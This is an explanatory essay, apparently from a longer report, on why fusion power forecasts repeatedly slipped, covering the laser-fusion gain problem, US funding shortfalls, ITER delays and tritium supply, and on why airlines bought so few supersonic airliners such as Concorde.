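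The lasers draw far more electricity than they deliver as light. Estimates of the electricity used per shot range from about 300 MJ, reported by the American Institute of Physics, to about 400 MJ in Physics World's *National Ignition Facility's ignition milestone sparks fresh push for laser fusion*. The record shot released only 2–3% as much energy, in the form of heat.

A laser fusion plant produces more electricity than its laser uses only if three numbers multiply to more than 1: the efficiency of the laser, the target gain, and the share of the heat that turbines convert into electricity. If the turbines convert 40%, NIF's laser, which is about 0.5% efficient, would need a gain of 500 just to power itself. A modern laser with an efficiency of 20% would need a gain of 12.5. At a gain of 50, that laser would use a quarter of the plant's electricity, and at 100 it would use an eighth. Riccardo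 Betti of the University of Rochester told Physics World that a power plant would need a gain of at least 50–100.

The plant would also have to fire several times a second, while NIF fires about once a day. Even if every daily shot matched its record yield, NIF's output would average 100 watts.

High yields also wear out the machine. Debris has damaged NIF's optics, and in *National Ignition Facility Update* (2026), NIF's director, Brunton, blamed delays in maintenance funding for letting the problem develop. The laboratory cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 MJ to 1.9 MJ while it refurbished the 32 worst-affected beamlines. It plans to upgrade the laser to 2.6 MJ, which should produce more than 30 MJ of fusion energy, a gain of about 12. Brunton describes the changes as modest and says they use existing designs and established suppliers, but the upgraded laser will not start until 2032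 even if the funding arrives on time.

### Ten years away, then thirty

Between 1951 and about 1958, the first forecasters predicted a working demonstration fusion reactor within ten years, according to GAO's *Fusion* (1979), an audit for Congress. Recent successes encouraged them. Engineers had built the first fission reactor, which splits heavy atoms, only four years after the discovery of fission, and had developed the hydrogen bomb in less than three years.

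IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from a US think tank, describes how these hopes failed. The Princeton physicist Lyman Spitzer planned three machines of increasing size, ending with a prototype power reactor that would run within a decade. His theory treated the particles in a plasma as independent of each other. The first machine reached only about half the expected temperature, and the plasma escaped much faster than he had calculated. US funding rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958, but the plasma kept escaping. By the mid-1960s, nobody knew whether a machine could confine it long enough to be useful. The forecasters missed their date because they had set it for an engineering project before the science existed, not because of practical constraints or a lack of money.

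The best-known later forecast was more careful, because it allowed decades for the stages after the physics and attached a condition to the start. In February 1968, David J. Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid (reprinted in Temming, *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*). His forecast implies a date between 1993 and 2003 if development began on time.

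Experimental results then improved sharply. In 1968, Soviet researchers announced that their tokamaks had held a plasma at 10 million degrees for up to 0.02 seconds. British scientists confirmed the results with a new laser thermometer in 1969, and laboratories around the world began building tokamaks.

In the 1970s, officials set dates for scientific breakeven, the point at which fusion releases as much energy as it takes to create the conditions for it. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected magnetic fusion to break even in the late 1970s. By 1979 the date had moved to the mid-1980s. The best result from the large tokamaks of that generation came in 1997, when the Joint European Torus in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. Forecasts for inertial fusion were worse. Officials told Congress in 1975 that it would break even in fiscal year 1978,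 but the National Ignition Facility first did so in December 2022. Breakeven is a proof of principle that comes before manufacturing and deployment, so neither caused these delays.

### Five budgets and five dates

The most detailed forecast is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), published by the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which ran US energy research before the Department of Energy existed. The plan describes five funding paths, called "Logics", and gives an estimated date for a demonstration reactor under each.

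| Path | How the government would fund it | Demonstration reactor runs | Total cost from 1978, in billions of 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research continues at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | No total |
| II | New projects wait until money is available | Early 21st century | 16.2 |
| III | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV | Many projects run at once, and money is a secondary limit | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
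| V | The government meets all reasonable requests immediately | About 1990 | 20.1 |

Going faster would have saved money up to a point. Path IV would have cost less than Path II because it meant fewer years of running costs. Only Path V, which included many more large facilities, would have cost substantially more.

ERDA worked out Path III in the most detail. Its main sequence had three large tokamaks after the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, which was already planned for Princeton:

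1. An ignition test reactor, started in 1979 and finished in 1985.
2. An experimental power reactor, started in 1985 and finished in 1991.
3. A demonstration reactor, started in 1991 and finished in 1998.

The plan was explicitly conditional. The planners warned that it was "not a roadmap to be followed blindly to the end goal", and they also prepared a pessimistic version of Path III, in which the demonstration reactor ran in 2005.

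However, the main schedule left almost no time to learn from each machine. Each one was due to start in the year its predecessor was finished, before researchers could have run many experiments on the earlier one. The first of the three was due to start in 1979, two years before the Princeton machine was expected to run. The planners knew that overlapping the work raised the risk, but they assumed it would succeed each time when they set the reference date of 1998.

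### The warning of 1979 and the Act of 1980

Three years later, federal auditors at GAO reviewed the programme and concluded that earlier breakeven predictions had been too optimistic and that engineers could not yet have identified all the problems ahead. They warned that a complex tokamak might prove uneconomic and that, with the materials of the time, its inner wall would last ten years or less. They asked the Department of Energy to stop suggesting that fusion would soon be commercially viable.

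The department's own long-range forecast was fairly cautious. Its officials expected significant amounts of commercial fusion energy between 2025 and 2050, and the audit gave a minimum of about two decades between the start of commercialisation and a significant contribution to US energy supply. The officials had allowed time for diffusion. Their forecast could still prove correct, although an early date within that range is now very unlikely.

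The U.S. Congress nevertheless set ambitious dates in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* (1980), which called for a demonstration plant before the end of the century and a smaller engineering device running by 1990. The Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). When President Jimmy Carter signed the final version, he described the plant as a national goal for 2000.

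The programme received $466 million for fiscal year 1983, 24% less than the $616 million the Act envisaged, according to GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983). The department dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant, planned one intermediate machine instead, and hoped that industry would do the rest. Industry representatives told the auditors that companies would not commit large sums until a prototype had proved that fusion was commercially feasible.

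Even full funding under the Act would probably have been too little. Congress had adopted roughly the date of Path III, which required $715 million in 1983, measured in 1978 dollars. After inflation, the Act's figure for that year was worth only about 60% of that amount.

### Was fusion short of money?

Paz-Soldan argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that governments funded fusion at a "sub-critical level" for much of its history. Budgets rose after the 1970s oil crisis and collapsed when oil became cheap again. Paz-Soldan directs a fusion research centre and so has an interest in larger budgets, but the figures support much of the argument.

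| Fiscal year | Path III budget, in millions of 1978 dollars | Actual budget, in millions of dollars of the day | Actual budget in 1978 dollars, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 715 | 466 | 300 |
| 1990 | 746 | 318 | 160 |

The programme received less than half of the planned amount in 1983 and about a fifth in 1990. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) reports that an official panel proposed in 1990 that a demonstration plant should run in 2025, assuming the annual budget would rise to $620 million by 1996, but the budget that year was $244 million. Congress told the department to stop organising the work around a schedule, and the government closed the Princeton reactor in 1997 and left the ITER project in 1998. The United States built no major machine to follow the Princeton reactor in the sequence planned in 1976 (Dean, 2004).

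Some spending was wasted because funding stopped too early. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory built the Mirror Fusion Test Facility, a very large machine of another type, but the government shut it down in 1986 before it ran any experiments.

The United States therefore ended up close to Path I, which its planners had warned might never produce a power system. Nobody followed Path III, so its date of 1998 was never tested.

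### What money could not have bought

The plan gives one estimate of how much time more money could save. Path V, with every reasonable request met at once, would have delivered a demonstration reactor about eight years before Path III, but would still have taken about 14 years from 1976.

The Princeton reactor is a useful test of the planners' judgement because the government did pay for it. In 1976 the planners expected it to run in mid-1981, and it produced its first plasma in December 1982, a delay of 18 months, which is small for a machine of this kind. The scientific results fell much further behind schedule. The department expected breakeven in 1986, but the reactor didn't use a full deuterium-tritium fuel mix until 1993, and its highest fusion power was only about a quarter of the power used to heat the plasma.

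Physicists also lacked knowledge that construction money could not produce on demand. In 1982, West German researchers discovered by accident a state called high confinement, in which a plasma suddenly holds its heat much better. ITER's design depends on this state. Under Path III, engineers would have started the ignition test reactor three years before the discovery. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that, more than four decades after the discovery, physicists in Lausanne produced a model that reliably predicts how much heating power is needed to reach high confinement.

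A faster programme might have made the discovery sooner, since it would have run larger machines. Dean thinks that magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition by 2004 if the government had built a compact test machine proposed for the early 1990s. Ignition means that the plasma keeps itself hot. Dean chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, so he is partly defending his own work, but his guess is reasonable because researchers can't learn how a burning plasma behaves without building a machine that produces one.

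The time needed for materials testing depended heavily on funding. Engineers need to know how a reactor wall behaves after years of bombardment by neutrons. The department halted construction of a test facility in Washington state that would have collected the necessary data in about three to five years. A senior official told GAO that the smaller machine still available would take 500 to 2,000 years. Spending more would have removed nearly all of that delay, but testing would still have taken three to five years because samples accumulate damage only while they are in the beam.

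A rough calculation can separate the effect of the planners' optimistic schedule from that of the lack of money. It assumes that each of Path III's three machines runs 18 months late, as the Princeton reactor did, and that the first two each get three years of experiments before construction of the next begins. The demonstration reactor would then start in about 2009 instead of 1998. On these assumptions, the planners' neglect of delays and learning time accounts for about a decade of the delay. The lack of money accounts for most of the rest so far, unless the physics would have failed in some way that nobody has yet discovered.

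In the letter *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022), a physicist with 60 years in the field, recalls that the reactor was said to be ten years away when the programmes were ten years old, and 30 years away when they were 30 years old. People used to make the same joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft. Turchi argues that engineers improved those engines by building and testing new versions quickly, but fusion machines are usually too large and expensive for that, so each mistake can delay a programme by a decade.

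### ITER

ITER most closely resembles the next machine in the 1976 plan. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed it after their 1985 summit, and its members now also include the European Union, Japan, South Korea, China and India. It is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not generate electricity.

Politics and finance took up most of the first two decades. In the 1990s, the partners could not agree to pay for construction, and then they argued over whether to build in France or Japan. They signed the final agreement in 2006.

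| Schedule in force | First operation | Deuterium-tritium experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | Mid-2020s |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the 2024 schedule replaced a brief first plasma with a longer period of research on a more complete machine. Even so, the delay is about 18 years. In 2006 the members expected construction to cost about €5 billion, and estimates now exceed €20 billion.

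Much of this delay came from manufacturing and integration. ITER's members contribute finished parts instead of cash, so companies on different continents make pieces that have to fit together almost perfectly. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma, consists of nine sectors from South Korea and Europe. Some arrived with edges too far out of shape for the welding robots. Inspectors also found corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, which protect the very cold magnets from heat. ITER had to remove and repair a module it had already installed. The French nuclear regulator also held up assembly in 2022 while it questioned the safety case, and the pandemic slowed factories and delayed deliveries.

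These problems are practical constraints that a forecast based on laboratory results would miss, and none of them casts doubt on the physics. The political decision to divide the work among ITER's members made the problems worse, since a single buyer could have ordered all nine sectors from one supplier. But the members needed to give work to their own industries to justify the expense at home, and a cheaper or simpler project might not have won their support.

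Assembly has recently gone better. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of nine modules almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Europe delivered its last vessel sector in October. In late November a crane lowered the seventh module, weighing about 1,400 tonnes, between two others, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027.

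The next task is harder to rehearse. Twelve robots must weld the nine sectors into a ring without distorting it (Hochwarth, 2026, *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*). The six months gained are also measured against the 2024 schedule, which had already added nine years. The gain suggests that the managers now estimate assembly times well, but it recovers very little of the earlier delay.

### Fuel for the first plants

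Tritium supply could easily delay the first few fusion power stations, though it has not yet delayed any because nobody has built one that needs it. Each deuterium-tritium reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules. One gigawatt of fusion power for a year is 3.2 × 10¹⁶ joules, which takes about 1.1 × 10²⁸ reactions and burns about 56 kilograms of tritium. If turbines convert 40% of the heat, a plant that supplies one gigawatt of electricity would burn about 140 kilograms a year.

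The world's civilian stock of tritium, a fusion fuel, is only about 25–30 kilograms. Nearly all of it is a by-product of a type of fission reactor developed in Canada, and about 5.5% of it decays each year. The whole stock would fuel a one-gigawatt fusion reactor for roughly six months.

Fusion plants must therefore breed tritium in a blanket of lithium around the plasma. The margin is narrow because each reaction consumes one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can make one new tritium nucleus if it hits lithium. Some neutrons escape or hit something else, so designers add lead or beryllium, which release extra neutrons when struck. They aim to breed slightly more tritium than the plant burns.

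Small differences in this breeding ratio greatly affect how soon one reactor can supply the tritium to start another. A reactor with one gigawatt of fusion power and a ratio of 1.05 gains 2.8 kilograms of tritium a year, so it would take about two years to collect the five kilograms that another reactor might need. With a ratio of 1.01, it gains only 0.56 kilograms a year, and collecting five kilograms would take about 12 years, partly because some of the stock decays in the meantime. At 0.95, the reactor could not supply itself. Nobody has yet run a fusion machine on tritium from its own blanket, so the real ratio is unknown.

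### From the first plant to the hundredth

The Dutch physicist Niek Lopes Cardozo has argued that long construction times would also make fusion spread slowly after the first plant works. Engineers can learn from one generation of plants only after building and running it. Investors who want faster growth must pay for the next generation before they have those lessons or any income from the previous one.

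Suppose the first one-gigawatt plant starts in 2040 and every plant takes ten years to build. If investors wait for each batch to run before ordering one twice as large, the world would have three plants in 2050, seven in 2060 and 31 in 2080. Those 31 plants would supply about 1% of the electricity the world uses today. With a build time of three years, the same rule would produce 31 plants by 2052.

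Investors could refuse to wait ten years for a fusion plant to be built. With that build time, doubling the number of running plants every three years would require about nine plants under construction for each one in operation. If all nine shared a design fault, the owners would discover it after spending most of the money. With a three-year build time, only one plant would need to be under construction for each one in operation.

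This argument applies to any large plant that is slow to build, not just to fusion plants. Its weak point is the assumption about construction time. Most of it would not apply to a company that could make small reactors in a factory, and several companies say they will do this.

### Have private companies changed the outlook?

The first argument for private fusion is that investment has grown. Investors had put almost nothing into fusion companies by 2015, about $1 billion by 2020 and roughly $7 billion by 2024, according to a chart in Paz-Soldan's essay. In 1983 industry was waiting for the government to build a prototype, but now companies are paying for their own. The US government also pays some of them when they reach agreed technical targets. US regulators have decided not to treat fusion plants like fission reactors, which could shorten the wait for approval.

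The technology has also changed. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes magnets from a tape that remains superconducting in very strong magnetic fields. For a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power. A tokamak with stronger magnets can therefore be much smaller than ITER. Smaller machines should be quicker to build, which would address both Turchi's complaint and Lopes Cardozo's.

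IFP considers it likely that at least one of the dozens of companies will build a working reactor, and expects that making it competitive on cost will be harder. The first claim is plausible if the companies' approaches are different enough to fail independently, but they share several unsolved problems, including wall materials and, for those that use tritium, breeding it.

Fusion companies have set early dates. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Commonwealth planned to run its test tokamak, SPARC, in 2025 and later moved the date to 2027. It hopes to open a power station in Virginia in the early 2030s.

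Published results are far behind these plans. In August 2026 the company Fuse announced that a single shot had produced 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons, which it called the highest yield by any commercial fusion company (Proctor 2026, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*). Even if every neutron came from a deuterium-tritium reaction, the shot released less than four joules. NIF's record is more than two million times as large. However, neutron counts understate the progress of companies whose fuels release few neutrons, and companies still building their machines have no yield to report.

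In October the Canadian company General Fusion heated a plasma to about 12 million degrees, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). A Princeton tokamak reached 60 million degrees in 1978. General Fusion compresses its plasma mechanically, which might one day be much cheaper, so the lower temperature is better evidence that its work is at an early stage than that its method is poor. Another company, Pacific Fusion, did not break ground on its research and manufacturing campus in New Mexico until August, according to NNSA (2026), the US nuclear weapons agency.

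Supply chains are also beginning to matter. Commonwealth's 2021 test magnet used 267 kilometres of superconducting tape. SPARC's main ring alone needs 18 larger magnets, which will take at least 4,800 kilometres, and each power station would need more. Orders on this scale have encouraged manufacturers to expand, which should make tape cheaper.

Construction times give less reason to hope for rapid progress. Commonwealth began building at the SPARC site in 2021, so a first plasma in 2027 would mean six years of work. ERDA's planners allowed the same time for an ignition test reactor in their 1976 plan. To open a power station in the early 2030s, the company would have to settle much of the station's design before SPARC had run for long.

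## Why did airlines buy so few supersonic airliners?

Unlike fusion power stations and molecular factories, supersonic airliners reached commercial service. The Anglo-French Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Planners in the 1950s and 1960s had expected airlines to buy hundreds of supersonic aircraft, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the only buyers were the state airlines of Britain and France. The United States cancelled its supersonic airliner in 1971 without building one.

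Concorde worked technically, but airlines bought few supersonic airliners, mainly because each seat cost far more to fly than on a large ordinary jet. Restrictions on supersonic flight over land also ruled out many possible routes. Engineers and economists had reported both problems years before Concorde's first commercial flight.

### A market for hundreds

By the 1950s, airliners had been getting faster for decades. Jets were starting to replace piston-engined aircraft, and military aircraft had already passed Mach 1, the speed of sound. Many people in aviation expected supersonic airliners to replace ordinary jets in the same way.

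Britain's Supersonic Transport Advisory Committee first met in 1956 and reported in 1959. It estimated that airlines might buy 150 to 500 supersonic aircraft, and that a transatlantic model would cost $210–270 million to develop. The committee accepted that supersonic flights would be more expensive at first, but it expected technical progress to shrink the difference. It also warned that another country could capture the market if Britain waited.

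The British government's final figure for development was $3.25 billion, according to *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1980), a chapter of a study for the US Congress. That is 12 to 15 times the committee's estimate, although inflation accounts for part of the increase. In 1965 the official estimate was still only $400 million.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran the supersonic programme and commissioned the market forecasts. The first forecasts suggested sales of 25 to 125 aircraft, but later ones rose to 500 and eventually to more than 800. Over the same period, studies for the FAA by the RAND Corporation and the Stanford Research Institute found "no direct economic justification" for the programme. The Office of Technology Assessment blamed the higher forecasts partly on "wishful economic thinking" and noted that the FAA's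 leaders had publicly supported the aircraft throughout the 1960s.

The comparison with the first jets was misleading. An airline sells seat-miles (one seat flown one mile), so an airliner's output depends on its size as well as its speed. *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market*, another chapter of the OTA study, gives these figures:

| Aircraft | Entered service | Seats | Cruising speed (miles per hour) | Seat-miles per hour |
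|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-6 (piston) | 1948 | 58 | 300 | 17,400 |
| Boeing 707 (jet) | 1958 | 122 | 525 | 64,050 |
| Boeing 747 (wide-body jet) | 1970 | 405 | 575 | 232,875 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 90 | 1,300 | 117,000 |

The 707 was 75% faster than the DC-6 and had twice as many seats, so it produced 3.7 times as many seat-miles an hour. Concorde had a smaller cabin than the 707 but was so much faster that it produced 1.8 times as many seat-miles an hour. The 707 was the competitor planners had in mind in 1959, but by the time Concorde entered service, its competitor was the 747, which produced twice as many seat-miles an hour as Concorde. The forecasters had assumed that ordinary jets would stay roughly as they were.

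### What speed costs

A faster aircraft can make more trips in a day. At the speeds in the table, the 3,600 miles from New York to Paris take 6.3 hours in a 747 and 2.8 hours in Concorde. But the time spent on the ground, climbing and descending doesn't shrink in proportion. On flights of more than about 2,000 nautical miles, a supersonic airliner therefore does only about twice the work of an ordinary jet with the same number of seats. At 1,000 nautical miles, the advantage falls to slightly over 60%.

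Almost everything else about supersonic flight raises costs. Drag increases sharply near Mach 1, so designers choose a thin body and narrow, swept-back wings. The thin body leaves little room for passengers, and the wings give poor lift at low speed. Engines that work best at Mach 2 are loud and inefficient during take-off and landing. Friction and compression heat the aircraft's skin, which limited Concorde, with its aluminium structure, to about Mach 2.2. Titanium would have allowed Mach 3, but it was harder and riskier to use.

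These limits left Concorde with very little spare payload or range. Passengers and cargo could make up only about 6% of its take-off weight, compared with 20% for a 747. If its range had been 2% shorter, it could not have crossed the Atlantic. Engineers could not easily quieten the engines, because silencers would have shortened its range too much.

The OTA figures allow a rough comparison of costs per seat-mile. OTA estimated that a supersonic airliner based on 1970 designs would cost 3.6 to 4.0 times as much to build as an ordinary jet of the same size. Since the supersonic aircraft flies twice as many seat-miles, its construction cost per seat-mile is 1.8 to 2.0 times as high. Crew pay per seat-mile falls by half because each trip takes less time. OTA expected even an improved supersonic airliner to burn 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per seat-mile. In the table below, a wide-body jet's total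 cost is set at 100, and the split of that total among the four rows is invented.

| Cost per seat-mile | Wide-body jet | Multiplied by | Supersonic airliner with the same number of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the aircraft | 25 | 1.9 | 47.5 |
| Fuel | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Crew | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Everything else | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | | 137.5 |

The total is close to OTA's own estimate that a supersonic airliner would cost 35–45% more to run. Fares would have had to rise by the same proportion.

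Concorde cost about twice as much to buy as a 747 and, because of its small cabin, produced half as many seat-miles an hour. Its purchase price per seat-mile would therefore have been about four times as high if both aircraft had flown the same number of hours. British Airways' Concordes averaged 2.6 flying hours a day in their early years instead of the planned 7.5, which nearly tripled the purchase cost per seat-mile.

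### How many passengers would pay?

OTA described an analyst's attempt to estimate what passengers would pay for speed. The analyst studied routes where travellers had chosen between propeller aircraft and jets around 1960, and between Concorde and ordinary jets in the 1970s. Business travellers paid about 2.6 times their hourly income to save an hour of flight, and other travellers paid 1.3 times. At those rates, a business traveller earning $20 an hour would pay about $180 extra to reach Paris 3.5 hours sooner, and a tourist with the same income would pay about $90.

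The same analysis predicted how passengers flying between New York and Paris in 1995 would choose between supersonic and ordinary aircraft. About 80% would fly supersonic if the fare were 25% higher, but only about 35% would if it were 75% higher. OTA called such estimates imprecise, and they depended on incomes rising as expected, but they show why a modest increase in cost could remove much of the market.

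Even a popular supersonic airliner would sell fewer aircraft than an ordinary one, because each does the work of two ordinary jets. If 35% of passengers switched, an airline that had needed 100 ordinary jets would need 65 of them and only 17 or 18 supersonic ones. The manufacturer would then have to recover its development costs from fewer sales. Concorde's development cost of $3.25 billion comes to $6.5 million per aircraft if airlines buy 500, $22 million if they buy 150, and $232 million if only 14 enter service.

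Price and sales therefore affect each other. In one OTA illustration, airlines buy 100 supersonic aircraft when fares are 1.5 times the ordinary level. Better technology then cuts costs by 10%, which attracts more passengers and more orders. The longer production run cuts costs by another 7%, and sales reach about 175 aircraft. The reverse happened with Concorde, as each cancelled order spread the same fixed costs over fewer aircraft.

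### The sonic boom and the lost routes

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves along its whole length. As these travel towards the ground, they merge into two sharp changes in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail, which people hear as a boom like a crack of thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies faster than sound, so everyone along the route hears it.

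US officials learned early that the public disliked sonic booms. After military test flights over St. Louis in the early 1960s, 90% of the residents interviewed felt that the booms interfered with them in some way, and 35% found them annoying. A B-58 bomber broke windows while setting a coast-to-coast speed record and led to more than 10,000 complaints. When the FAA arranged repeated booms over Oklahoma City in 1964, 27% of residents said they could not accept them permanently. Most thought they could live with the noise, but an airline network would have exposed tens of millions of people to it.

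These reactions convinced Boeing, which was designing the American aircraft, that the plane could fly supersonically only over water. That removed about a third of the trips in the original market estimates. If sales fell in proportion, a forecast of 500 aircraft would drop to about 330. With the programme expected to cost around $4.5 billion, the programme cost per aircraft would rise from $9 million to nearly $14 million. The government was due to recover its investment only when Boeing delivered the 300th aircraft, which left little margin for further loss of sales. This calculation is optimistic because it ignores the passengers whom higher fares would drive away.

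The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the rule prohibited supersonic speed instead of limiting the sonic boom because researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of boom. A supersonic airliner could still fly over land below Mach 1, but it then had the costs of a supersonic aircraft without the speed.

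### The American aircraft that nobody built

President John F. Kennedy announced the US programme in June 1963, the day after Pan Am reserved six Concordes. The government wanted an aircraft larger and faster than Concorde, built of titanium and able to fly at Mach 2.7. Three manufacturers submitted designs in January 1964, and none met the requirements for both range and payload.

The FAA chose Boeing's design in December 1966, although Boeing had not solved its problems with weight, range and engine noise. The wings moved outwards for take-off and swept back for supersonic flight. This mechanism added 25 tons, so in 1968 Boeing abandoned it and started again with fixed wings. Boeing had agreed to pay for the whole development of the 747 but resisted paying even a quarter of the cost of the supersonic project, which suggests that it did not trust the larger sales forecasts.

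Stricter limits on airport noise made the design even heavier. By the end of the decade, the supersonic aircraft was expected to carry two-thirds as many passengers as a 747 and cost twice as much to buy. Boeing told the government that it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production at its own expense.

By then the project had become a national political issue. Opponents objected to the boom, the noise near airports, and spending public money on an aircraft for wealthy travellers. They also feared that exhaust gases would damage the ozone layer. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 203 to stop the funding, and the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring it. The country had spent about $1 billion on the project over eight years.

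OTA concluded in 1980 that fears about the atmosphere had been overblown, so the votes that ended the programme may have rested partly on a mistake. But they probably did not deprive airlines of a profitable aircraft. Airlines had reserved 122 of them, but this was weak evidence of demand because they had committed little money. Reservation fees and other airline contributions came to $81 million, or about $660,000 per aircraft, compared with a price of tens of millions of dollars each.

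### Why Concorde survived

Britain had similar doubts about Concorde, but its 1962 agreement with France was a treaty with no withdrawal clause. A government that withdrew could have owed the other hundreds of millions of dollars. Both countries also had reasons to continue that had little to do with profit. British officials wanted to save an aircraft industry that had lost the market for ordinary jets to Boeing and Douglas, and the French government wanted to build up its high-technology industries. The decision to produce Concorde is therefore poor evidence that anyone expected airlines to want it.

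At one point airlines held options on more than 100 Concordes, but nearly all withdrew. British Airways and Air France bought nine at $80 million each, and the British and French governments gave the airlines the rest after production ended in 1979. The programme, including production and operating losses, cost more than $4 billion.

Both airlines lost money on Concorde in almost all of the first few years. London to New York was the only profitable route. British Airways later made an operating profit by dropping its other scheduled routes and raising fares, but only because it did not have to recover the cost of developing or buying the aircraft. It had found a market among people who would pay a great deal to save a few hours, but about half a dozen aircraft were enough to serve them.

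### Was the 1973 oil shock to blame?

Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, two years before Concorde entered service. Few aircraft planners had foreseen the increase, and it hurt supersonic airliners most because they burned so much fuel. The old forecasts were arguably reasonable until oil prices rose.

We can estimate the effect from OTA's figures. In one design study, doubling the 1976 price of fuel raised the total cost of running a supersonic airliner by 33% and that of an ordinary jet by 19%, so fuel made up those shares of their costs in 1976. If fuel had cost a quarter as much before the shock, the price rise would have made a supersonic seat-mile about 14% more expensive relative to an ordinary one. A supersonic airliner that was 40% more expensive to run than an ordinary jet would have become about 60% more expensive. On this estimate, two-thirds of the final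 difference existed before the shock. The increase would have been larger for Concorde, which used more fuel per seat than the design in the study.

The dates also count against the defence. In the late 1950s, a British estimate put the operating cost of a supersonic flight between New York and London at five times that of the jets then in service. British manufacturers on the advisory committee doubted the economics from the start. The RAND and Stanford studies appeared in the early 1960s, and the Oklahoma City tests took place in 1964. The 747 entered service in 1970. Pan Am and TWA gave up their Concorde options in January 1973, nine months before the oil embargo, and the US overland ban followed that spring.

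Soviet planners worried much less about profit than Western airlines did, and their country produced its own oil, but the state airline Aeroflot still withdrew its supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144. An Aeroflot director later said it had become too expensive to run. The comparison with Western airlines is imperfect because the Tu-144 also had a short range, a poor safety record and a cabin so loud that passengers passed notes to each other.

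The oil shock probably reduced Concorde's sales, but it can't explain a shortfall of several hundred aircraft. Forecasters knew about the high unit cost and the sonic boom, but they assumed that engineers would reduce the cost and that the public would tolerate the boom.

### Another 400 aircraft by 2010

Optimistic forecasts continued after Concorde production ended. *Prospects for Future Long-Range Aircraft*, also part of the 1980 OTA study, cited a predicted market of 300 to 500 advanced supersonic airliners by 2010. Its own calculations assumed 400, which would have replaced about 850 ordinary jets. No supersonic airliner was in service in 2010.

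This forecast corrected one of the earlier mistakes by counting only long routes over water, but it still depended on costs that nobody had achieved. Industry officials believed that, with vigorous research, the extra cost of running a supersonic airliner could fall from 35–45% to 20–30% by about 1990. OTA repeatedly warned that this might not happen, and its figure of 400 was a conditional estimate of the market if someone built a successful aircraft. The figure also drew on working papers from Boeing, Lockheed and Douglas, which would have been among the companies building the aircraft.

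NASA had been spending about $10 million a year on supersonic airliners when it proposed a research programme that would have cost $662 million over eight years. Congress never funded the programme, and the existing work ended in 1981. NASA and the manufacturers tried again in the 1990s with a design for 300 passengers, but they stopped in 1999 because airport noise limits were tightening and the aircraft still could not compete on cost per seat-mile. The second attempt suggests that money alone would not have produced 400 aircraft by 2010.

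### New aircraft and new rules since 2025

Recent work has concentrated on making the sonic boom quieter. NASA's X-59 is a research aircraft that carries only a pilot. Its nose takes up nearly a third of its length and its engine sits on top, which is intended to keep the shock waves from merging. The target is a 75-decibel "thump" (Daleo 2026, *X-59 Officially Changes Hands From Lockheed to NASA*). OTA reported in 1980 that designers already understood the physics of a quieter boom, so proving the principle for a full-sized aircraft has taken more than 45 years.

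The X-59 first flew in October 2025 and passed Mach 1 on 5 June 2026 (Hatfield 2026, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*). A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet (Aviation Week 2026, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*). NASA took ownership from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, on 18 November (D'Urso 2026, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 QueSST After Acceptance Review*), after more than 40 flights. NASA still has to measure the aircraft's sound at ground level. It will then fly the X-59 over several US communities and ask residents what they think, much as the FAA did in Oklahoma City with far louder aircraft.

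The US government has not waited for those results. In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban, and a year later the agency proposed a replacement. The proposal would let airlines fly at any speed over land if the sudden change in air pressure from the boom stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface. The FAA's 1963 specification had allowed 1.5 at cruising speed, about 14 times as much. A bill to end the ban also passed the House, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026).

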